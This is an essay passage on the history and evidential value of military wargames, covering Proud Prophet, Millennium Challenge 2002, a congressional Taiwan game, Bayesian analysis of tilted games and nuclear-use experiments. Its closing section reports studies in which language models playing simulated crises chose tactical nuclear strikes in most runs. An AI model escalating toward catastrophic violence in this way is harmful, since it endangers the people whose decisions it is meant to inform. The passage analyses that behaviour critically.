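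Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND, brought such games to Kennedy's officials during the Berlin crisis. In a July 1961 paper for the White House, he had argued that if the West used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should fire a few to frighten Moscow and bargain with it, rather than to win a battle. That September he ran games on the crisis for officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The organizers reported that it was strikingly hard to get a fight started. Schelling thought players learned from being surprised, since nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent will do some of those things. Because the Berlin players held back, however, they never tested his advice to use a few nuclear weapons to bargain.

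### How Weinberger came to play

Schelling also wanted an exercise on a superpower crisis for Kennedy's most senior officials, but McNamara opposed it, according to War Room. Schelling tried again in November 1981, when he met Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He wanted to test the existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis, with both men personally involved.

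Weinberger had a practical reason to agree, because the Pentagon and outside experts were offering him competing strategies for a war with the Soviet Union. Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who observed the game, lists some of them in his 2012 book *The Second Nuclear Age*. They included demonstration nuclear shots, strikes to kill the Soviet leadership, attacks on Soviet bases in the Far East, a NATO advance into Eastern Europe and a Chinese attack on a second front. Weinberger set up a small group at the National Defense University to sort through such ideas, under Phillip Karber, a defense analyst who reported directly to him and the chairman.

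Weinberger agreed to play on the condition that his role stay secret, because he feared that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved and that a leak might alarm the Soviets at a tense time. Karber therefore stood in for him, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones. Each morning Karber went to the Pentagon or telephoned to discuss the war with Weinberger and Vessey and decide what to do next.

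The Hoover Institution lists Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs under President Johnson, among the players in the Sigma games on Vietnam. Proud Prophet was therefore not the first wargame in which a chairman took part, although some accounts call it the first for both a secretary of defense and a chairman.

Preparation took a year and a half, during which Karber's staff wrote scenarios and rules, ran a trial simulation and held a separate game on mobilizing industry. According to the educational objectives in the after-action report, players were to face decisions while a threat was still ambiguous, become familiar with the events that might trigger a war, and experience the decisions of a global conflict. They were also to explore the risks and benefits of escalating with conventional forces and look for chances to end the war. The game was mainly for teaching, though it also had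 some research questions. The designers needed a world war to break out to meet these objectives, so its outbreak in the game is not evidence of how likely one was. The players' choices after the war began are more informative.

The game was free play, so the teams chose their own moves instead of following a script. Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others played Red, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Schelling directed the control team.

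Blue used its modified SIOP together with MC 14/3, NATO's strategy since 1967. Under MC 14/3, NATO would first try "direct defense", stopping an attack at the level of fighting the enemy had chosen. If that failed, it would move to "deliberate escalation", intensifying the fighting step by step, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The last resort was a "general nuclear response", an all-out attack on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, where required, cities and industry.

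### From artillery shells to general war

War Room bases its summary of the game on a 2022 interview with Karber and a New York Times article by the journalist William Langewiesche. The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to work out who was responsible, then moved its forces into defensive positions along the entire West German border.

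The Soviet Union and its allies soon attacked. NATO held, but its line was shaky in the north, near the Dutch and Belgian borders. The Soviet side used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases to reduce the number of aircraft attacking its tanks.

When Warsaw Pact troops began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery shells. Red replied in kind to stop reinforcements from reaching the front, and the front stabilized. According to the theory behind limited nuclear use, the Soviets should then have accepted a ceasefire. Instead, both sides turned to theater nuclear weapons, which have a longer range, and damaged ports and bridges across Western and Central Europe. Poland suffered especially. The two governments explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other's explanations.

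The war then escalated to strategic nuclear weapons, aimed only at military targets. The targets included the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, but the strikes also damaged cities. The war also spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. By then Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, while the continental United States and the Soviet heartland were untouched. Blue had exhausted direct defense and deliberate escalation, and Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response.

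About half a billion people died in the simulated strikes. Bracken writes that at least as many would have died later from radiation and starvation. The game's last message was "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here," according to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025).

Proud Prophet ended badly even though it used real war plans and included the real secretary of defense, the kind of realism that, the history of the RAND games suggests, makes players careful. One likely reason is that its players were losing a war. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studied 26 later games in the RAND tradition, found that players used nuclear weapons in only two, and in both, American troops were also facing serious defeat.

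NATO's doctrine also contributed to the escalation. War Room concludes that the leaders on both sides did not want a nuclear war but got one by carrying out their existing strategies. This conclusion is narrower than the popular lesson that any limited nuclear war must become total. MC 14/3 set out what NATO should do if each step failed, and the final step was general nuclear war, so a blue team that kept following it against an opponent that kept responding would eventually reach that step. The most useful thing to learn from Proud Prophet is why Blue did not stop when the front stabilized, although it could have.

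### Two witnesses and a redacted report

The National Defense University finished its after-action report on Proud Prophet in January 1984, and the Pentagon declassified part of it in December 2012. Censors had removed most of the findings, including the passages on their "real world implications". Nearly all the dramatic details about the game come from Bracken and Karber.

| Subject | After-action report, as released | Bracken and Karber |
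|---|---|---|
| Scale | More than 200 people, 12 days of play over seven weeks | Several hundred people, playing around the clock |
| Course of the war | Teams, objectives and Red's strategic plan | Every step from the attack on Bonn to general nuclear war |
| Deaths | – | About half a billion, before radiation and starvation |
| Lessons | Observations that the report calls tentative, most of them withheld | Limited strikes did not stop the Soviets, and the players misread Soviet doctrine |
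| Effect on policy | Withheld | Weinberger and Vessey dropped several strategies |

Accounts date the start of Proud Prophet to either 2 May or 13 June 1983. A seven-week game that began on 2 May would have ended in late June, so 13 June is probably when the simulated fighting began.

Bracken and Karber were both at the game, and their accounts are the best evidence anyone outside the government has seen. Bracken moved between the two sides and recorded how they made decisions, so he could see when they misunderstood each other. But he published his account 29 years after the game, and Karber gave his interview 39 years after it. Karber had also helped create the game and played the secretary of defense, so he is the main witness to the success of his own project. Bracken had long worked on questions about nuclear war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* counts him among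 the "nuclear theologians" who argued, mostly out of public view, about whether the United States should prepare for a long nuclear war.

Later accounts have embellished the story of Proud Prophet. Schelling's proposal to Weinberger was about testing war plans, but The National Interest's *Could America Really Win a "Limited" Nuclear War?* reports that the Reagan administration ran the game partly to test the "Madman Theory", the idea that a leader can frighten opponents by seeming irrational enough to start a nuclear war. *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, a post on a personal blog, quotes a passage describing many simulated scenarios, with and without China or Britain, that all ended in Armageddon.

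That last difference matters because a single run cannot establish a pattern. The after-action report and War Room describe one continuous war, which shows that limited strikes can lead to catastrophe even when leaders want to avoid it, but not how often that would happen. War Room adds that games in 2004 and 2018 had similar outcomes. This is some evidence of a pattern, though other designers may have built those games on similar assumptions.

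Another weakness is that no Soviet official took part. Karber's lesson that the Soviets would answer limited strikes with massive retaliation therefore reflects what American specialists expected them to do. Red's written plan made preserving the Communist Party's power its first goal, and one of its principles was to use truces to regroup. A team following that plan might well treat an offer of restraint as a trick.

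The strategist Albert Wohlstetter started from the same premise about the Party but reached the opposite conclusion, that Soviet leaders would try to limit a nuclear war because losing control of it could destroy the Party (quoted in Costlow 2023, an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy). General Danilevich's later testimony fits both views. Brezhnev's fear at the launch button suggests he would have readily accepted a ceasefire, while the General Staff's faith in striking first suggests its officers would have urged him not to wait.

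According to the after-action report, signals that one side considers simple and clear are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". This lesson does not depend on guessing Soviet intentions, and it is stronger because Americans played the red team. Blue and red misread each other even though they shared a language, in many cases had the same employer, and faced no real deaths, so Washington and Moscow would have had a harder time understanding each other.

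### What Reagan and Weinberger had already said

Bracken's claim about Weinberger and Vessey is the best evidence that the game changed anyone's mind. He says they found many strategic concepts irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and that these were "immediately thrown out". Among them were early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands). Weinberger and Vessey also accepted that limited strikes in the game had not made the Soviets stop.

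Elsewhere Bracken has described the main lesson differently, saying that "we were woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis". Schelling had told Weinberger much the same about senior leaders before the game, and Weinberger agreed to play partly for that reason. When he left convinced that leaders were unprepared, the game may have confirmed what he already suspected. The lesson still had value, since he would have felt the problem for himself.

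Bracken also thinks the result moderated how the administration talked about nuclear war, but the dates fit this poorly. In October 1981 Reagan told a group of newspaper editors that he could imagine the two sides using tactical weapons against troops in the field without either major power "pushing the button". But on 17 April 1982, more than a year before the game, he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He repeated the line with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, which makes it easy to mistake for a conviction he reached after Proud Prophet.

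Weinberger's public position had also shifted. In May 1982 newspapers reported on a secret Pentagon planning document that called for American forces to be able to "prevail" in a long nuclear war. In August he wrote to newspaper editors that the administration did not "endorse the concept of protracted nuclear war" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The blog post questions the letter's consistency, because Weinberger also wanted forces that could respond in a "measured and prudent" way to an enemy he said was preparing for such a war.

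Critics did not believe him. The Cato Institute's *Reagan's Nuclear Defense Strategy* argued that the essence of his program was "escalation control", which would make a long but limited nuclear war easier to fight. The program, which Weinberger said would cost $180 billion, included 100 MX missiles in hardened silos, 100 B-1 bombers, new submarine missiles and communications that could survive an attack. The New York Review of Books found little new in his report to Congress for fiscal 1984, which it said expressed the same principles as earlier administrations in cruder language.

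By June 1983 Reagan and Weinberger were publicly denying that they planned to fight and win a nuclear war, while they prepared for a long one in their budgets and secret guidance. The denials may have been sincere or a response to bad publicity. Only private records from before the game, not his speeches, could show whether Weinberger privately believed in controlled escalation until Proud Prophet.

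Experts had doubted the idea of limited nuclear war from the beginning, so the game did not overturn a consensus. Another Arms Control Wonk post (2010) quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who warned in 1959 that "it takes two to keep a war limited". Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* (1976) calculated that any militarily significant attack on nuclear forces would kill so many people that the idea "loses meaning". The officers who briefed Kennedy on the SIOP in 1961 had told him something similar. Others kept defending limited use, and Costlow quotes one scholar who judged that using nuclear weapons on the battlefield was at least as likely to check a war's expansion as to promote it.

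### What happened to the ideas that Weinberger dropped

Limited nuclear strikes remained in American and NATO plans after Proud Prophet, which suggests that the game did not end official belief in limited nuclear war. NATO kept MC 14/3, which included deliberate escalation, as its strategy until 1991. In the United States, Frank Miller's team began a revision of the SIOP in 1985 that added usable limited options, and Weinberger supported it. Colby's *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* places the Reagan administration among those under which flexible nuclear planning "came to fruition". Colby advocates such options, but his history matches Miller's on this point.

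NATO rehearsed limited nuclear use again in November 1983, about five months after Proud Prophet, in the command exercise Able Archer 83. According to Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013), Blue, the NATO side, asked permission on the morning of 8 November for "initial limited use" of nuclear weapons against fixed targets it had chosen in advance. The simulated strike did not stop Orange, the Warsaw Pact side. Late on 9 November NATO's supreme commander requested a further strike. It was approved the next afternoon and carried out on the morning of 11 November, after which the exercise ended.

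Able Archer is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks. NATO had probably planned the exercise before anyone could have absorbed the results of a secret American game. The scenario also assumed that the limited strike would fail, so it doesn't show that its designers had confidence in limited war. The National Security Archive reports that the supreme commander decided beforehand "to reduce the level of nuclear exchange" between the two sides. His reason is unclear, and nothing links the decision to Proud Prophet.

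Launch on warning also persisted. Nate Jones, a historian of Able Archer quoted by the critic Michael O'Donnell, writes that in these years each side "began to rely upon the doctrine of Launch on Warning". Thirty years after Proud Prophet, the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, but it kept the ability to launch that way.

Bracken also says Vessey spent the next several years revising the war plans to give more weight to conventional forces and long-term competition with the Soviet Union. The game may well have prompted part of this, since Vessey had the authority to order the revision and had just watched the old plans fail. But the US Army had already adopted a new doctrine for deep conventional attacks in 1982. Some accounts also link the game to Reagan's missile shield, which he had announced in March 1983, before play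 began.

Even if Weinberger came to doubt that a small strike would stop the Soviets, he could have kept limited options in the plan to give the president a choice other than killing hundreds of millions of people. The survival of those options is therefore consistent with Bracken's account of what Weinberger learned, but it counts against the larger claim that the game turned American policy away from limited war. Rautenbach writes more cautiously that the game "contributed to a shift", but the nuclear plans show little sign of one.

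### Other reasons for a change of tone

The administration did become more conciliatory toward Moscow from late 1983, but other causes are better documented than Proud Prophet. In May 1983 the House passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze. The New York Review of Books noted at the time that the administration's nuclear policy faced serious criticism in Congress, among allies and in world opinion. That autumn Reagan watched *The Day After* and received another briefing on the SIOP.

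The war scare over Able Archer followed, when some Soviet officials apparently feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. On 18 November, a week after it ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that he and Secretary of State George Shultz had discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan read a CIA memorandum in June 1984 on Soviet military preparations during the scare and called the events "really scary".

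Historians still argue about how dangerous the scare was, and the CIA played it down in a 1984 review, but Reagan believed the danger was real, and that belief is what matters for explaining him. His diary and the account of his reaction to the memorandum connect the scare to his thinking. Nothing yet released connects Proud Prophet to his thinking in the same way. Weinberger may have told him how the game ended, and it would be strange if he never mentioned it, but War Room doesn't describe him doing so. Reagan also had his own reasons to fear nuclear war long before the game.

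### Limited war after the Cold War

The belief that nuclear war can be kept limited, which Proud Prophet supposedly ended, still has defenders. Wilson and Saetren (2016), in *Quite Possibly the Dumbest Military Concept Ever*, complained that the Pentagon was debating whether a limited strike could make Russia back down. The Heritage Foundation (2025) argued that limited nuclear war "may be unfamiliar, but it is not improbable", and criticized the assumption that any attempt to limit one must fail.

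The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes one of the center's wargames. The center is part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. In the scenario, Russia moves into a Baltic state to show that NATO cannot defend every inch of its territory, then uses a few nuclear weapons to stave off defeat. North Korea stages lethal provocations at the same time. The organizers asked which choices by the United States and its allies would discourage further escalation and help end the war, almost the same question that Proud Prophet's players had faced.

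These later games show that one secret game in 1983 did not settle whether a nuclear war can be limited for the institutions that plan for one. Proud Prophet's players may still have learned from it, since an official can study how to limit a nuclear war because he thinks it possible, or because he thinks an enemy might start one anyway. Most of the people who took part have left government, and their successors cannot read the game's main findings.

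### What the withheld pages could show

Releasing the rest of the after-action report would most help explain what happened when the front stabilized. A log of messages and decisions could show whether red considered a ceasefire, whether blue offered one in words red could recognize, and whether Schelling's control team delayed or altered any messages. It could also show whether the teams fought one war or replayed parts of it from different starting points.

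The records might also show which decisions Weinberger made himself. The game ran around the clock, but he and Karber usually conferred in the morning, so Karber may have ordered some strikes on general instructions or on his own judgment. If so, Karber, the game's designer, made some of the decisions that accounts attribute to the secretary of defense. Notes of their conversations would be the closest available record of Weinberger changing his mind.

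Tracing the game's influence on policy would require other documents. Weinberger's and Vessey's papers from before June 1983 could show whether they had taken launch on warning or early nuclear use seriously. Orders issued in the following months to revise war plans might cite the game or give unrelated reasons. Minutes of Weinberger's meetings with Reagan could show whether the president ever heard about the half billion deaths in the game.

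Declassification has changed the history of 1983 before. The National Security Archive fought for 12 years to obtain a report on the war scare by the president's intelligence advisory board. The board judged that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" during Able Archer (National Security Archive, 2015). But the State Department also quietly removed records on the war scare from its public official history. The National Security Archive republished them in November 2025.

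## How scenarios, players and referees shape the result

Organizers settle much of a game's result before anyone plays, when they choose the crisis, invite the players, write the rules and appoint the referees. Afterwards they decide what the report will include and who may read it. Any of these choices can lead to the conclusion a sponsor wanted, sometimes unintentionally. Jacquelyn Schneider argues in an essay on the Hoover Institution's website that outsiders can learn more from the "outer game" than from the play itself. By this she means who called the game, who played, and how the results became public.

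### Scenario, players, rules and report

A scenario determines which questions the players face. In most recent American games about Taiwan, according to Schneider, China has already chosen to invade, and the players discuss how to defend the island but not whether to. A few years earlier, games about China were more likely to begin with an accidental clash at sea. Players tried to calm the crisis, and the games generally led to calls for carrier visits, patrols and exercises with allies. The Taiwan games lead to calls for arms and munitions. The change in scenario could produce this change in recommendations even if no player's view of China changed.

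Organizers can also invite people who will probably agree with them, or people whose agreement will be useful later. From 1995 to 2000 the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, picked rising officers and civilians for 20XX, a series of games on future weapons. One of them, Robert Work, became deputy secretary of defense in 2014 and cited the games as an influence on his strategy of investing in autonomous and unmanned systems. His account is good evidence that the games affected him, though he may have favored such systems before he was invited.

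Officials sometimes refuse to play because they distrust the organizers. In 2009 Douglas Lute, who coordinated Afghanistan policy at the White House, urged colleagues to boycott a Pentagon game on how many troops to send. He expected the game to produce the number the Pentagon already wanted, and he thought their attendance would give it "the legitimacy that it does not deserve", according to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars*, which Schneider quotes.

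Rules can be just as decisive. In the early twentieth century, supporters of airpower in the US Army asked the Army War College to include aircraft in its games. The facilitators restricted what the aircraft could do, so the planes hardly affected the outcome, and opponents of airpower could then cite the games as evidence against buying them. The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin calls the referee the "dominant player", because whoever decides what each move achieves controls the game world that everyone else sees. He recommends analyzing the referees' behavior as closely as the players'. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study that applies wargaming practice to AI judges, endorses this recommendation.

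Finally, a sponsor can choose which results to publicize. In 2020 the Pentagon told reporters about a game at Strategic Command on Russian tactical nuclear weapons, in which Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had played. The game's conclusion was that the United States needed a tactical nuclear option of its own. The Pentagon almost never discloses such games. Schneider suspects that it made an exception because supporters of these weapons wanted to secure funding before the Trump administration ended. Outsiders could not check the game's conclusion because they saw only what the Pentagon released.

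Referees have also changed results to please their superiors. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played out their attack and lost several carriers. The umpires canceled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002). American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle. People retell this story because the game turned out to be right, but umpires have presumably also canceled results that were wrong, and those cases are forgotten.

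### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the American military also refloated its own sunken fleet in an exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002. Joint Forces Command, a now-closed headquarters that developed new ways of fighting, ran the exercise to test three of its own concepts. One was "effects-based operations", which means planning attacks around the effect they should have on an enemy. The exercise took three years to plan, had a budget of $250 million and involved 13,500 people, according to *The US Military Rigged a War Game*, an article in the newsletter Spoils of War. Most of them worked at command posts.

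Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force, which resembled Iran's. Early in the game, he sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organizers then reset the game, restoring the ships and the dead, barred his team from further surprises and played on for another two weeks, according to Washingtonian. Van Riper quit in protest, and the American team won the second round easily.

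People disputed at the time whether the organizers had scripted Blue's victory. The organizers had a legitimate reason to refloat the ships, since 13,500 people had come to train and the exercise had barely begun. A reset doesn't weaken the evidence if the report keeps the first result. The restrictions on Red did more damage, because the new concepts were supposed to work against a real enemy who could do something unexpected, and beating a red team that was not allowed to do so proved little.

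Blue's first defeat is better evidence than its later victory because it went against what the organizers wanted. But it was only one battle, won by an unusually inventive commander. Joint Forces Command never recovered its credibility, and War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, co-written by a member of the red team, says teachers used the exercise for over a decade as an example of how not to run a wargame.

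### Congressman Gallagher's Taiwan game

On 19 April 2023, members of the House committee on competition with China spent an evening playing out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2027. In the game, they advised the president on military, economic and diplomatic responses. Think tank staff played China, and a facilitator decided the results. The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, was one of the most outspoken critics of China in Congress.

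In *Chairman Gallagher Remarks*, the prepared text of his opening speech, Gallagher (2023) anticipated "sobering outcomes" and complained that business leaders were not taking the threat seriously enough. He also said the committee had opened parts of the game to an audience to show how seriously Congress took the possibility of war.

After the wargame, Representative Gallagher concluded that the United States must "arm Taiwan to the teeth" and clear a $19 billion backlog of weapons it had promised, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *U.S. Reps Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi lead committee members in wargame* (2023). The committee was already considering a military aid package worth billions of dollars. Ashley Hinson, another Republican member, said the exercise "reaffirmed what we already know", that Xi Jinping thinks about invading Taiwan every day. Schneider objects that the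 game could not have reaffirmed this, because it provided no new information about Xi's intentions.

Most exercises have no record of what players thought before play. Gallagher's speech is such a record, and it suggests that the game confirmed what he already believed. The only surprise he reported was how much time the members spent on economics and finance. The Democrats, led by Raja Krishnamoorthi, had different priorities from his and had asked for that part of the game.

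Gallagher openly hoped to give his colleagues "a sense of urgency", and a game can do that without misleading anyone. But the game's result was weak evidence for the arms package, because the scenario assumed both that China would invade and that the United States should resist. Other members may have learned more than he did, but no published record shows what they thought beforehand.

### How far one disaster should move a player

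Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much officials can learn from a result built into a game. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain danger is real, such as leaders losing control of a war over Taiwan, and then plays a game that ends in disaster. How much the official should raise that estimate depends on how often the game would end in disaster if the danger were real, and how often it would if the danger were not real.

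Suppose the game ends in disaster 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 80 percent of the time when it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and 90 of those games would end in disaster. It would not be real in the other 900, but 720 of those games would end in disaster too. The danger is real in only 90 of the 810 disasters:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%

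The official should move from 10 percent to about 11 percent, however frightening the evening was. Now suppose a different game ends in disaster 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent when it is not:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

| Game | Disaster if the danger is real | Disaster if it is not | Belief after a disaster | Belief after a peaceful ending |
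|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted toward disaster | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Less tilted | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |

The last column shows that officials can still learn from a tilted game when it doesn't end as designed. In both games, a peaceful ending is half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so it should lower the official's belief in the danger to about 5 percent. Van Riper's first attack was also informative because he won a game that the organizers had built to show off Blue.

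Nobody knows these percentages for a real game, but players can estimate them roughly by asking the designer how the game could have ended differently. The ending is evidence about the real danger only if something in the game depends on the real world, such as experienced players who decide much as leaders would, or rules based on weapons tests. If the designer wrote the disaster into the script, the game is equally likely to end in disaster whether or not the danger is real, so the official should keep the estimate at 10 percent.

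### Nuclear games that disagree

Games about nuclear war have ended very differently, partly because their designers asked different questions. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied 26 American games from 1958 to 1972 to find out why the senior officials playing them held back from nuclear attacks. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, the lack of a military need in nine and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They raised ethics in three and the danger of setting a precedent in one, according to Ludvik's review of the study, *Article Review 120* (2019).

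John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, took part in some of Schelling's games a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, he remarked that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". The senior players in these games were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, so the choice of players may have affected the results a good deal.

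Ludvik mainly objects that Pauly gives too little information about the scenarios. The appendix describes one only as a "Poland crisis". If Soviet troops were putting down an uprising, as they did in Hungary in 1956, nobody would expect NATO to use nuclear weapons, and the players' restraint would mean little. Ludvik also questions how Pauly classified the players' reasons in about a quarter of cases, although this matters less for the finding that they held back.

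A game called DETEX may be the best piece of evidence in the set. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible and to minimize the risk of using them, but the American players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Like the peaceful ending in the Bayes example, their response is informative because the designers had set up the game to favor the opposite outcome.

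More recent games have ended worse. CSIS and MIT ran a game about a US-China war over Taiwan 15 times, and three runs ended in general nuclear war, according to *Nuclear War Games*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. The designers wanted to find out which features of a war would make nuclear use more likely, and they left out ethics and wider political considerations, so three in 15 is not an estimate of the risk in a real war. Even in this game, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, because there were so few runs. The blog post concludes that actions on the battlefield cannot control nuclear escalation once it starts, but 12 of the 15 runs ended without general nuclear war.

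The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, drew the opposite lesson from Azure Dragon, an October 2025 exercise on the same war. Its 15 players were academics, officers, congressional staff and think-tank experts. Keay and Peters (2026) report in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* that the use of nuclear weapons in the region "would not automatically spiral" into an all-out exchange. To extend the exercise, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model play both sides in hundreds of simulated wars. Under conditions like those of the exercise, catastrophic escalation occurred in 2 percent of runs. In another set, the United States used nuclear weapons against the invasion force early in the war, and 13.7 percent of runs ended in a general nuclear exchange.

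Keay and Peters wanted the simulations to "test, extend, and substantiate" their theory that a limited nuclear war can settle into a fragile balance. But they had written the theory into the model's instructions, so the runs may show what the theory implies but are poor evidence that it is true. Keay and Peters also recommend more nuclear weapons for the Pacific and suggest that using them first may be America's "only viable option" in a conventional war with China.

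The two sets of results differ less than the conclusions people draw from them. A 13.7 percent rate of general nuclear war is well within the range of rates consistent with a result of three out of 15. The two camps differ in how much risk they would accept. An official who finds a one-in-seven chance of general nuclear war intolerable could cite Keay and Peters's own figure as an argument against striking first.

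### Many runs, random assignment and independent opponents

Repeating a game shows how much the result depends on who attended, but officials learn slowly from repeating a game with a tilted design. If the first game in the Bayes example ended in disaster ten times in a row, the official should raise their estimate from 10 percent to about 27 percent, only slightly higher than after one run of the less tilted game. Even that increase assumes that the runs are independent and that the official knows how far the designer tilted them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares the problem to a butcher weighing the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

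Random assignment deals with part of this problem. If every team plays the same scenario but only randomly chosen teams get a certain weapon, a difference between the groups probably comes from the weapon, because any bias in the scenario affects both. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used this method in the game on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons that Schneider described in her Hoover interview. Each of the 115 teams played the cabinet of a fictional country whose neighbor had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. Some teams had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbor had the same attack against them, and the rest were in both situations or neither.

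No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the neighbor invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces, and 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons. Every team that did so had the cyberattack. Among teams with the cyberattack, 21 percent of those that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of those that were. Players whose teams were vulnerable and lacked the cyberattack often held back because they doubted their own weapons would work. But some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch or handed the decision to an automated system, which could cause a war by accident.

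This game had no opponent or referee whose choices could shape the result. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, and the second scenario was the same whatever the team had done in the first. This made the teams easy to compare, but it also meant that no adversary could surprise them. Nine percent is only about ten teams, so the gap between 21 and 11 percent depends on just a few teams.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, ran a larger experiment with an online game called SIGNAL. In each of 425 games, three players competed for points over a few rounds under fixed rules, with no referee. Two players had nuclear weapons, and in about half the games, chosen at random, they also had weapons with a low explosive yield or an electromagnetic pulse. Experts disagree about whether such weapons make nuclear war more likely.

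Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of the games, whether or not they had the extra low-yield weapons. The fixed number of rounds explains some of this, because nobody could retaliate after the last one. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, the share fell to 61 percent without the extra weapons and 66 percent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. They also surveyed 208 people about similar crises. In the survey, 33 percent of respondents without the extra weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with 64 percent of those with them. A sponsor could therefore cite the survey to argue against low-yield weapons or the game to argue for buying them.

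| Games | Players | How play worked | Share with nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-nuclear game, first scenario | Professionals and students from several countries | One written plan per team, no opponent | 0% |
| Cyber-nuclear game, second scenario | Same players | Same, after an invasion | 9% |
| SIGNAL | Volunteers recruited partly online | Three rivals competing for points | 73% |

These games differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. SIGNAL's players were not officials, could lose only points and had no colleagues to talk them out of a strike. Reddie and Goldblum found that players who had worked in national security were not significantly more or less likely to use nuclear weapons at some point in the game, so the format may matter more than inexperience.

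Neither experiment shows what the players learned, because both measured behavior. Schneider and her colleagues surveyed their players after each scenario, mainly about the reasons for their choices. SIGNAL's players answered questions about their background before they began. Neither team asked players for the same opinion before and after the game, so we can't tell whether a player who refused to launch arrived determined never to launch or decided during play.

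An independent red team protects against the limits of the designer's imagination. Van Riper thought of an attack that the planners of Millennium Challenge had not prepared for. They could still overrule him, so a red team needs both a clever commander and some protection from the sponsor. At a minimum, referees should record every result they cancel and explain why. Epstein also cites advice in a British military handbook to rotate referees and have someone challenge their rulings.

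### Language models as players

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could make wargames easier to repeat because they can play hundreds of games in hours. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. The results have often been alarming. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play 21 nuclear crises against one another, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them, according to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). Schneider said of her own team's experiments, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," according to The Decoder.

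Panda and Reddie think games played by language models provide evidence about the models but not about people. They suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer another explanation. In their game, two AI players found ways out of a border crisis, and did so again after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and could not separate the effect of this goal from other differences between their game and Payne's. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, found a similar problem in a strategy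 game where models rushed to launch nuclear weapons in 78 percent of matches. Ricci attributes the one-sided launches mostly to a rule that made launches secret and simultaneous, rather than to a failure to understand deterrence. Scenarios and rules can therefore influence AI players as much as human ones.

There is some evidence that models can stand in for people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated participants reproduced the pattern of results from three experiments on individual foreign-policy decisions. Such simulations could help a designer decide which version of a game to try on people. But the original experiments were well known, so the models' training data may have included their findings. League and Dawson saw a similar problem in games set in the Napoleonic era, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever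 had happened in the game.

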